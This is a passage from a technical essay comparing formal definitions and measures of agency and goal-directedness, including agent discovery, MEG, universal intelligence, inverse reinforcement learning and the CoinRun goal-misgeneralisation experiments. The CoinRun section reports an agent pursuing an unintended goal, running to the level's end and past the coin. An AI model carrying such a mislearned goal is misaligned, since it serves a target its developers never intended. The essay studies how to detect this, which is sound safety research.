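This approach helps less with predicting what a frozen policy will do in new surroundings. Suppose a mouse trains with the cheese always on the right and learns to turn right. Training with the cheese on the left would have produced a mouse that turns left, so the training process adapts, and the algorithm identifies getting the cheese as its utility. But if we freeze the mouse's policy and move the cheese to the left, the mouse still turns right. The algorithm's result is correct about the training process but doesn't show what the mouse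 learned.

Considering the creation process also means that whether a system counts as an agent depends on its history. If training and a random number generator produce identical policies, only the training process would have adapted to a different environment.

### What counts as a mechanism

MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of Kenton's co-authors, object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm gives opposite results for the two versions.

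Their example is the mouse that sees the cheese. In an ordinary causal graph, the position of the cheese, the mouse's move and the outcome are all object-level variables, and the algorithm finds no agent. (As Kenton and colleagues wrote it, the algorithm would return an error, because every object-level variable needs a mechanism.) But we can instead treat the position of the cheese as the mechanism of the outcome, since it determines which move gets the cheese, and the mouse's choice of left or right as the mechanism that fixes its move. The mouse's response to what it sees is then an arrow between these mechanisms. This arrow is terminal, because the outcome affects nothing else and the mouse has no reason to prefer either side if its move doesn't matter. The algorithm now finds an agent, although the mouse hasn't changed. MEG avoids this problem because its definition uses ordinary causal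 graphs.

The best reply is in an appendix where Kenton and colleagues derive a mechanised graph from repeated play. A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward after each choice. In a two-round example, the algorithm chooses arms $X^1$ and $X^2$ and receives rewards $U^1$ and $U^2$.

1. The mechanism $\widetilde{U}^1$ affects the first reward, and the first arm and reward affect $\widetilde{X}^2$, the rule for choosing the second arm.
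2. Leave $X^1$ and $U^1$ out of the graph. The path from $\widetilde{U}^1$ through $U^1$ to $\widetilde{X}^2$ becomes a direct arrow.
3. Merge the two reward mechanisms into $\widetilde{U}$ and the two choice rules into $\widetilde{X}$. Observing a merged mechanism means observing it in the second round, and intervening on it means setting it in both rounds.

The result is a graph for a single round, with a terminal arrow from $\widetilde{U}$ to $\widetilde{X}$. An arrow between mechanisms is thus shorthand for ordinary learning from earlier rounds. The algorithm correctly identifies the arm as a decision and the reward as its utility. In the forum discussion, Everitt said that this appendix perhaps deserved more emphasis, because it derives a natural division of the variables using only the object-level variables of a repeated game.

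I think this answers most of the objection, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round. Suppose the cheese stays on one side for a hundred moves before someone switches it to the other, and a mouse follows a fixed rule of trying both sides and then staying with the side that had the cheese. If a round is a hundred moves, the position of the cheese is an object-level variable that the mouse discovers during the round. The mouse's rule is the same in every round, so the mouse isn't an agent. If a round is a single move, the position of the cheese is part of a mechanism that stays the same for many rounds. The mouse adapts to it by changing which side it prefers, so it is an agent.

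The same choice arises for language models whose weights no longer change. In a forum post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that such models can learn some things from the prompt. The model's policy is frozen if a round is a whole conversation, but if a round is a single exchange, the policy for that exchange can depend on what the model learned in earlier exchanges.

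Ryan Carey raised a similar difficulty in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post. He wrote that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the system's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from representing a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show that identifying agents is hard than to show how to do it.

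Everitt replied that a spinal reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. He therefore thinks the reflex reflects an agentic decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same about the ant. But natural selection also shaped kidneys and the colours of moths' wings, so by this reasoning almost every feature of an organism inherits agency. Nobody can rerun human evolution in another world, so for reflexes this is only a thought experiment. That may not bother Everitt, who wrote that the work's main value is in clarifying concepts and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

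He also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves rather than only through the process that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He called these thoughts half-developed.

The forum post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues extends this by treating adaptation as a matter of degree, whereas the original algorithm records only whether a decision rule responds. The post borrows Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. Experimenters could measure how quickly a system adapts by intervening on mechanisms at several timescales, and how effectively it adapts by comparing its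 performance with and without the intervention. A reflex would adapt only over evolutionary time and a frozen policy only through retraining, and describing them this way would leave less need to argue about whether either is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues assume that the equations of a mechanised model always have exactly one solution, even when the mechanisms form a loop. This assumption can fail when agents adapt to each other. If two people approach each other in a corridor and each wants to keep to the same side as the other, both keeping left and both keeping right are solutions. The later paper *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) puts the mechanisms in a separate deterministic model, which may contain loops. Each solution of that model yields an ordinary causal model of the object-level variables, so the corridor example has two such causal models, one for keeping left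 and one for keeping right.

In this version, a mechanism is a parameter, such as the weights of a neural network, of the function that determines an object-level variable. This makes the idea of a mechanism more concrete for AI systems, but the modeller still has to decide what to treat as a parameter and what as a variable.

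## Which definitions depend on more than one environment

Only one of the three definitions compares environments, although the argument from varied conditions recommends judging a policy by its behaviour across many of them. Orseau and colleagues' definition uses one trace and one environment, and MacDermott and colleagues' uses a policy's distribution over traces in one causal model. Kenton and colleagues' definition compares the decision rules that result from different environments, so it applies to whatever produces the policy rather than to the policy itself.

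However, "one environment" is less restrictive than it sounds, because one environment can contain many.

### Folding several environments into one

Take environments $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that use the same signals, with positive weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. Let $\xi$ be an environment that picks $\mu_i$ with probability $w_i$ at the start and behaves like it from then on. For any policy $\pi$ and history $h$,

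$$P^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_i w_i\, P^{\pi}_{\mu_i}(h),$$

because the policy contributes the same factors to every term. The expected utility in $\xi$ is then the weighted average of the expected utilities in the $\mu_i$. So a requirement on average performance over $k$ environments is also a requirement on performance in one. MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example is already folded in this way. "Cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" could be two environments, and the equal odds are their weights.

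A policy's average utility across environments doesn't show how it does in each one. With utilities of +1 and −1, a mouse that always goes left gets 1 in the first environment and −1 in the second, while a mouse that flips a coin expects 0 in each, so both mice average 0. An observer can recover the separate utilities only if the traces show which environment $\xi$ picked.

Folding also changes how MEG is calculated. When we score environments separately, each gets its own rationality parameter $\beta$, but folded environments share one. If the policy can see which environment it is in, the folded score therefore can't exceed the weighted average of the separate scores. For example, the always-left mouse scores 0.69 when the cheese is on the left, where it does as well as possible, and also 0.69 when the cheese is on the right, where it does as badly as possible. With the two environments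 folded at equal odds, it scores 0, because neither seeking nor avoiding cheese explains its behaviour in both.

Folding also lowers the best result a policy could achieve if the policy can't see which environment it is in. If the cheese is on the left with probability $q$, a mouse that sees the cheese can reach an expected utility of 1, but a blind mouse can reach only $|2q-1|$, by going to the more likely side.

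This also matters for Orseau and colleagues' method, which allows the environment to be a mixture that the agent is uncertain about. Suppose a blind mouse goes left in 20 trials and the cheese is on the left in 18 of them. If the agent hypothesis uses the folded environment with $q = 0.9$, going left is the best action every time, and the moves have probability 1/21 under the goal of getting cheese. If the mouse is instead assumed to know where the cheese is, two moves are mistakes and the probability is 1/3990. The moves have probability 1/21 in either case for a device that receives no observations. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore one half under the first assumption and about 0.005 under the second.

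### The always-left mouse

Now let the always-left mouse see the cheese and ignore it. Each maximum-entropy policy goes to the cheese with some probability $p$, and its expected log probability for this mouse's moves is $q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = q$, so

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \ln 2 - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the cheese's position. The table compares this mouse with a blind one that makes the same moves and with a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

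| Probability of cheese on the left | Always left, sees the cheese | Always left, blind | Always goes to the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse in the second column behaves identically in every row. Its score falls only because the cheese is less often where the mouse goes. The gap between its score and the cheese-seeker's is exactly $H(q)$, the uncertainty about the cheese's location that the cheese-seeker removes by looking. When the cheese is always on the left, there is no uncertainty, so the two mice have the same score.

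The blind mouse's causal graph has no arrow from the cheese to the mouse's move. Going left is its only optimal policy whenever $q$ is above one half, so it scores 0.69 even at $q = 0.51$ and drops to 0 at exactly 0.5. MEG doesn't reflect how small the advantage is at 0.51, because rescaling the utility function doesn't change MEG.

If the target variable is the mouse's final position instead of the cheese, always going left scores 0.69 in every row. The explanations "it wants to be on the left" and "it wants the cheese" tie at $q = 1$, but for the mouse that can see, the first is better in the other two rows. So one model can separate the two goals if it includes both positions of the cheese and gives each enough weight.

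MEG is computed only over the situations a policy actually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in the starting state, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose a mouse first chooses between two doors. Behind each door are ten choices, each worth +1 or −1. The mouse would always choose correctly behind door A and flip a coin behind door B. A policy that enters door A scores $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ and one that enters door B scores 0, although the two differ only in the first move. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG under interventions might help to separate true goals from ones that merely fit one distribution, but leave this to future work.

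### Why pursuing some goal is not a trace property

"Always gets the cheese" is a trace property. If each trace records one trial as the cheese's position followed by the mouse's move, a mouse has this property when every trace is (left, left) or (right, right).

"Reliably pursues some goal concerning the cheese" is different. Suppose it were a trace property $P$.

1. The cheese-seeker has the property, since its goal is to get the cheese. Its traces (left, left) and (right, right) must therefore be in $P$.
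2. The cheese-avoider also has it, since its goal is to miss the cheese. So (left, right) and (right, left) must be in $P$ too.
3. The always-left mouse has the traces (left, left) and (right, left), which are both in $P$. It would therefore have the property as well.
4. But the always-left mouse ignores the cheese, so no such $P$ exists.

The second step counts avoidance as a goal concerning cheese. Refusing to count it would fix the goal in advance, and "always achieves this particular goal" is a trace property. The difficulty comes from the order of the quantifiers, which requires a single goal that fits all the traces. If the only candidates are getting the cheese and missing it, two traces are enough to show a violation, one in which the mouse gets the cheese and one in which it doesn't. Adding traces can't remove the violation, so the requirement is a 2-safety property.

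Longer traces only partly solve this problem. If one trace contains many trials, a trace property can require the mouse to get the cheese in all of them or in none, and the always-left mouse fails as soon as the cheese changes sides. Orseau and colleagues' method uses a single trace to cover varied conditions in this way. But a mouse could flip a coin in the first trial to decide whether to seek or avoid the cheese, then repeat that choice in every later trial. Each of its traces would look like that of a mouse with a fixed goal, and only comparing traces would show that the goal varies.

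Orseau and colleagues' formula calculates the probability that a system is an agent from each trace separately. For one environment and a fixed number of steps, "this probability exceeds one half" is therefore a trace property. The formula can show that each of this mouse's traces looks goal-directed, but not that the traces share a goal.

### Adaptation as a failure of noninterference

For Kenton and colleagues' definition, the relevant record is a whole experiment. Let each record $r$ contain the setting of a mechanism $\widetilde{W}$, the settings $m(r)$ of all the other mechanisms, and the decision rule $d(r)$ that results. The rule never adapts to $\widetilde{W}$ if, for all records $r$ and $r'$,

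$$m(r) = m(r') \;\Rightarrow\; d(r) = d(r').$$

The condition "never adapts" has the same form as the pairwise noninterference condition that Coenen and colleagues use, with the mechanism $\widetilde{W}$ in place of the secret and the decision rule in place of the output. It is therefore a 2-safety property, and leave-one-out discovery searches for two records that together violate it.

"Adapts" is the negation, so two records can prove it, and further records can't undo the proof. *Hyperproperties* calls a property *observable* if a finite set of finite traces is enough to establish it. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) adds *$k$-observable* hyperproperties, for which $k$ traces are enough, so adaptation is 2-observable.

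Being an agent requires a terminal arrow as well as adaptation. The first condition for a terminal arrow is that the rule can respond when $W$ has no effects, which is 2-observable. The second is that the rule never responds when the decision has no effects, which is 2-safety. Two records can establish the first condition or refute the second, but confirming the second requires either testing every relevant setting or giving an argument that covers them all.

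A frozen policy trivially satisfies the formula because $d(r)$ is the same in every record. This is true even if the policy's moves violate noninterference, as the cheese-seeker's do. If retraining in a changed environment yields a different rule, the records that violate the formula are records of the training process, so the adaptation belongs to that process.

Kenton and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of timing. A *pre-policy* intervention happens before agents choose their policies, so they can take it into account, while a *post-policy* intervention happens afterwards, without their knowledge. Moving the cheese to see how a trained mouse copes is a post-policy test, and computing MEG in several environments would be one too. Agent discovery relies on pre-policy tests. A mouse can pass either kind of test and fail the other, so adding environments to MEG wouldn't make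 it equivalent to Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Folding does not preserve their definition either. It turns the setting of a mechanism into a random starting condition that the mouse observes, so a change of rule becomes one fixed rule that responds to an observation. A policy has the same distribution over traces under both descriptions, but agent discovery can give opposite answers. MacDermott and colleagues showed this by rewriting the mouse example with and without mechanism variables.

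### Adding up performance across environments

Some measures are explicitly defined over many environments. The best known is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which informally defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The environment sends a reward with each observation, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so specifying an environment also specifies what counts as success in it.

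*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) gives the formula as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. The set $E$ contains environments whose total reward is bounded by 1. This bound replaces a discount on later rewards. *Universal Intelligence* explains that an agent whose rewards lose 5% of their value at each step plans only about 20 steps ahead, and that for any such horizon some task requires a longer one.

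One of its examples shows what the sum measures that performance in one environment does not. A player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess and wins half the time. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.9, "one" wins only 18% of the time and "two" wins 81%. A player who keeps count of the results and adjusts does nearly as well with fair coins as a player who always guesses "one", and far better with biased coins.

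Formally, though, this sum can also be written using a single environment. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a *weighted intelligence measure* as any sum of values $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ with nonnegative weights $w_\mu$. If the weights have a finite total $W$, as Legg and Hutter's do, we can define a combined environment that picks $\mu$ with probability $w_\mu / W$. The measure is then $W$ times the policy's expected reward in the combined environment. The policy gets information about which $\mu$ was picked only through its observations, so a high score requires learning, even though the policy itself is a fixed function of histories.

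The weights cause the same problem as the probabilities of the cheese's location. They depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* calls the choice of language highly nontrivial. A language with a very short program for "cheese on the left" would favour the always-left mouse. Universal intelligence also measures success rather than goal-directedness. The cheese-avoider gets a low score wherever cheese brings reward, even though its consistent avoidance is strong evidence of a goal under MEG.

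Everitt and colleagues use additional environments only to set a standard. They estimate how well a system could do on the task being scored from its performance on simpler tasks. A score above 1 would mean that they had misjudged the system's capabilities. They also let an agent receive its task as part of its input, so that a single policy covers many tasks.

### Many rewards in one environment

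Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They compare two ways of sampling a deterministic policy. *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) picks one at random from all policies. *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \mathrm{URS})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \mathrm{UPS})}.$$

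A policy that is optimal for a larger share of reward functions gets a higher score. If a fair coin decides which sampling method to use, then by Bayes' rule $G$ equals $P(\mathrm{URS} \mid \pi_0)/(1 - P(\mathrm{URS} \mid \pi_0))$, the odds that $\pi_0$ came from reward sampling. This closely resembles Orseau and colleagues' comparison of devices and agents. Here random policies are the devices and optimal policies are the agents, but the evidence is a complete policy instead of one trace.

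Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets it. There are four deterministic policies, so UPS gives each probability 1/4. A random reward function is equally likely to favour getting the cheese or missing it, so the cheese-seeker and the cheese-avoider each have probability 1/2 under URS and score 2. The always-left and always-right mice score 0.

These scores don't depend on the odds of finding cheese on the left. A policy here includes an action for every state, and each action has to be optimal even if its state almost never occurs. So although there is only one environment, $G$ depends on what the mouse would do in situations it may never meet. MEG weights those situations by how often they arise, which is why the always-left mouse can score well on it.

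The reward functions have to be restricted, as they do for MEG. If every combination of cheese position and move has its own random reward, all four mice are equally likely under URS and all score 1. Xu and Rivera address this with *uniform sparsity sampling* (USS), which gives rewards to only some states or transitions. They expect policies that are optimal for such rewards to be more far-sighted.

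Since the ratio is hard to compute directly, they train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. In 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that kept moving and could reach more states looked more goal-directed. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B with a training signal on one random token, ten random tokens or every token of each text. A classifier that used the models' internal activations could tell these cases apart on a second set of maths problems. This shows that the kind of training has a detectable effect on the activations, but it is far from showing that the models given a sparse training signal pursue goals.

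### Thresholds on a score

MEG, universal intelligence and $G$ are numbers, while a hyperproperty is something a system either has or lacks. Setting a threshold on one of these numbers turns it into a hyperproperty. Security researchers did the same with leaked information. Noninterference, which forbids any leak, proved too strict in practice because even a password checker reveals whether a guess was right, so they set a limit on how much a system may leak.

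Yasuoka and Terauchi classify thresholds on how much information a program leaks. With four equally likely passwords, a login program that reveals only whether one particular guess is correct leaks 0.81 of the password's 2 bits. Noninterference is the case where the leak is at most 0.

In the mouse example, the secret is the cheese's position and the output is the mouse's move. This measure agrees with MEG when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The cheese-seeker leaks 0.69 nats (one bit), the mouse that follows the cheese with probability 0.8 leaks 0.19, and the always-left mouse leaks nothing. When the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, the always-left mouse still leaks nothing, but its MEG is 0.37, because MEG also counts success that comes from the odds, while the leak measures only how much the move depends on the cheese's position.

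When leaks are measured with Shannon entropy, as they are here, Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that both upper and lower bounds are hyperliveness properties if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. No finite set of traces can refute either bound, because further traces can push the average up or down. A similar argument works for MEG. Suppose a deterministic mouse can see the cheese and the number of possible starting conditions is unlimited. If all the starting conditions that occur are equally likely and the mouse gets the cheese in a fraction $f$ of them, its score is $\ln 2 - H(f)$. Whatever the results so far, enough further successes bring the score as close to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) as we like, and a suitable mix of successes and failures brings it to 0. Both "MEG is at least 0.5" and "MEG is at most 0.1" are therefore hyperliveness properties in this setting.

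Yasuoka and Terauchi also consider *min-entropy*, which is based on an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. With this score, however, additional traces can't reduce the measured leak, so a finite set of traces can refute an upper bound on it. *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2019) instead limits how many traces may share an observable input but differ in observable output. A similar limit on a training process could cap the number of different policies it produces.

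Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, offer a more flexible language. They replace "for all traces" and "for some trace" with averages, minima and maxima over traces, and compare the result with a threshold. One of their formulas gives the probability that an attacker's best single guess matches a user's password:

$$\max_{t_1}\; \mathbb{E}_{t_2}\; g(t_1, t_2).$$

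Here $t_1$ supplies the guess, $t_2$ supplies the password, and $g$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. MEG has the same structure. The guess is a maximum-entropy policy, and the gain is the log probability that it assigns to the moves in $t_2$, minus that of a uniform guess. (To write MEG in this language, one would have to add the candidate policies to the traces, since mice don't output them.)

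The language can also undo the averaging that comes with folding. Ahmadian and Torfah allow a quantifier to range only over traces that are related in some way to an earlier trace, so one can average the mouse's success over traces from the same environment and then take the minimum across environments. If the environments are equally likely, the always-left mouse and the coin-flipping mouse both get the cheese half the time on average, but the worst-case success rate is 0 for the always-left mouse and 0.5 for the coin-flipping mouse.

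The table sets out what each definition or requirement depends on. The entries for scores refer to thresholds on them.

| Definition or requirement | Object judged | Quantifier | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always gets the cheese | each trace | all traces | trace property |
| Pursues some goal concerning the cheese | set of traces | one goal for all traces | 2-safety, if the goals are getting and missing the cheese |
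| Agents versus devices | one trace in an assumed environment | average over goals and over devices | trace property, for a fixed environment and length |
| MEG | distribution over traces in one model | best predictor, averaged over traces | not a trace property; hyperliveness with unlimited, equally likely starting conditions |
| Never adapts | decision rules under different mechanisms | all pairs of records | 2-safety |
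| Agent discovery | decision rules under different mechanisms | some pair differs; no pair differs once the decision has no effects | 2-observable condition combined with a 2-safety condition |
| Universal intelligence | one policy in many environments | weighted sum over environments | bound on an average; folds into one environment |
| Ratio of likelihoods | action in every state of one environment | average over reward functions | property of the whole policy, not a trace property |

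## What a limited set of test environments can establish

A tester can run a policy in only a few environments and has to infer what it would do in the others. The most precise results on how much can be learned from a few environments come from inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of goals from behaviour. The goal is usually a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state, or to each state and action. The agent maximises the sum of these numbers, with later ones discounted.

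### Choosing the environments

In any single environment, many reward functions fit the same policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sets aside two reasons for this that no experiment can remove. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, and rewards, like utilities, have no natural unit or zero point. The remaining problem, *experimental unidentifiability*, is that a policy can be optimal for two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

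In their example, an agent in a grid takes a shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever its shortest path to x goes that way. A tester can find out by adding walls. If the agent settles at y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, then y is rewarding too. With a discount of 0.8 per step, y's reward must be at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of x's. Each observed choice gives a similar inequality, and testing in more environments leaves fewer reward functions that satisfy them all.

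If the tester can choose any transition probabilities, a few experiments are enough. Amin and Singh's algorithm assumes that the reward depends only on the state, that the agent's policy is optimal in each environment, and that the tester sees the whole policy.

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two is at least as good. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
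2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the best, with no way back. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent changes its mind gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The tester can search for this value in all the states at once.

The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 experiments would be enough.

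Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic case, in which the tester can only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square has reward 10, five have reward 1 and the rest have none. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, using standard methods to pick one reward function among those that fit. Even the best combination of mazes and method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. They propose instead choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case, and prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

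### When two environments are enough

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) needs only two environments because it assumes a soft-optimal agent, like the policies that MEG uses as predictors, rather than an optimal one. A soft-optimal agent's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another, while an optimal agent's choice shows only which is better.

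One environment still leaves a lot open. Let $T(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, and let $\lambda$ be the weight the agent puts on randomness, which is 1 divided by the rationality parameter $\beta$. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that $\pi$ is soft-optimal for the reward function

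$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

and that $v(s)$ is then the value of being in state $s$. Since $v$ can be anything, there is one free number for each state. The policy shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from reward now and how much from reward later.

Suppose a mouse lives in two squares, left and right. At each step it chooses a square and goes there, or stays if it is already there. From either square, it chooses right with probability 0.8. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$. The two choices of $v$ below give different reward functions, and both fit this policy exactly. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward that is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher for choosing right than for choosing left, so the mouse likes choosing right. If $v$ is $2 \ln 4 \approx 2.77$ higher in the right square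 than in the left, the reward does not depend on the action and is 2.77 higher in the right square, so the mouse likes being there.

Suppose the controls are swapped, so that choosing right takes the mouse to the left square, and the mouse knows this. A mouse that likes turning right still chooses right with probability 0.8, while one that likes the right square now chooses left with probability 0.8. Changing the discount factor would also distinguish the two mice. At $\gamma = 1/4$ with the original controls, a mouse that likes the right square chooses right with probability only 2/3.

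The general condition concerns pairs of functions $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ on the states. Two environments, with transition probabilities $T$ and $\tilde{T}$ and discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$, are *value-distinguishing* if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde{w}(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde{w}$ is constant. Cao and colleagues prove that at most one reward function, up to an added constant, then fits the policies in both environments. The mouse's two environments meet the condition. Subtracting the equation for the left square from the one for the right square shows that $w$ and $\tilde{w}$ differ by the same amount between the squares. Subtracting the equation for one action from the one for the other shows that these differences are opposite in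 sign. So both are zero.

There may be no reward function that fits the mouse's behavior in both environments. If this kind of agent is pursuing one goal in both, swapping the controls should change the log odds of choosing right by the same amount in both squares. If the mouse reversed its habit in the left square but kept it in the right, no reward function would fit, and the tester would have refuted that hypothesis.

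The theorem also assumes that the tester knows $\lambda$, both discount factors, both sets of transition probabilities and both policies exactly. In practice, two environments can meet the condition and still be nearly useless. Suppose that, instead of swapping the controls, the tester makes them send the mouse to the other square 1% of the time. The condition holds, but a mouse that likes the right square now chooses right with probability 0.7955 instead of 0.8. That difference would take about 32,000 moves to reach two standard errors. Cao and colleagues warn that the result is only as stable as the system of equations behind it.

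### The coin at the end of the level

A trained neural network may not be optimal in a new environment for any goal the tester had in mind. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave a well-known early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained a network for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. The network learned to reach the coin reliably.

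Then they moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate alone could have made the agent look like a moderately good coin-seeker. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and the trained agent ran past coins it could have collected.

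The 100,000 levels differed in layout, but none separated "get the coin" from "go to the end", so together they could distinguish these goals no better than a single level could. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These changes to training produced different policies, whereas moving the coin in a test only shows which policy training has already produced. Both require levels in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour.

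Moving the coin didn't establish whether the network had learned to move right or to reach the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". Yet the network's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with both "find yellow things" and "find lines", so only the new maze could show which the agent had learned.

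Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. An agent's goal has *misgeneralised* if the agent gets little reward in the new environment but the agent mixture still predicts its behaviour better than the device mixture does. They tested this in a 20 by 20 grid. For a policy that kept walking to where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. For a policy that had memorised a single route and wandered at random elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device mixture predicted its behaviour slightly better.

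MEG could not have told the two goals apart on the original levels either, because they get the same score if reaching the end always means getting the coin. MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that almost identical policies can score very differently if they start by going different ways. The mouse described earlier, for example, chooses correctly behind door A but flips a coin behind door B. However many environments a tester used, they would never see what the mouse does behind door B as long as it was free to enter door A. Blocking door A lowers its score from 6.9 to 0 without changing its policy, so the mouse would stop looking as if it had a goal. This differs from the CoinRun case, where the agent kept its skill when its surroundings changed but turned out to have a different goal.

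### Doing well under every change

When a policy does well in a very wide range of environments, we can infer something about what it knows. *Regret* is how far a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

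The theorem covers problems with a single decision that doesn't affect the rest of the environment, such as a diagnosis or a bet. The utility function is known, and the best policy must depend on how the environment works. The changes to the environment are *local interventions*, each of which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing or shifting it. They also include random mixtures of such interventions. The agent is told which change occurred and has to respond without retraining.

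For almost all such problems, the optimal policies under all these changes determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned problems, such as those where a variable affects the variance of the utility but not its average. If the agent has some regret, its policies still determine an approximate model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

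The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a mouse has to choose a side without seeing the cheese, which is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The tester announces that, with probability $p$, someone will put the cheese on the left whatever happens. The cheese is then on the right with probability $(1-p)q$, so an optimal mouse switches to the left when this probability falls below one half, at $p = 0.44$. The tester can work out from the switching point that $q = 1/(2(1-p)) = 0.9$. If the utility is 1 for cheese and 0 for none, and the mouse may have a regret of up to 0.1, it could switch between $p = 0.39$ and $p = 0.5$. Even if it switched at the same point as an optimal mouse, the tester would know only that $q$ lies between 0.81 and 0.99.

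Here, "learned a causal model" means only that anyone with access to all the agent's responses could reconstruct the model from them. A table listing the right response to every change would meet this definition, even if nothing in the system resembled a causal graph. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as informationally equivalent to the model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal, and they allow actions to affect the environment. The agent sees the full state, and any state is reachable from any other. It receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ subgoals, to be achieved in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From the agent's policy, one can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error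 of at most

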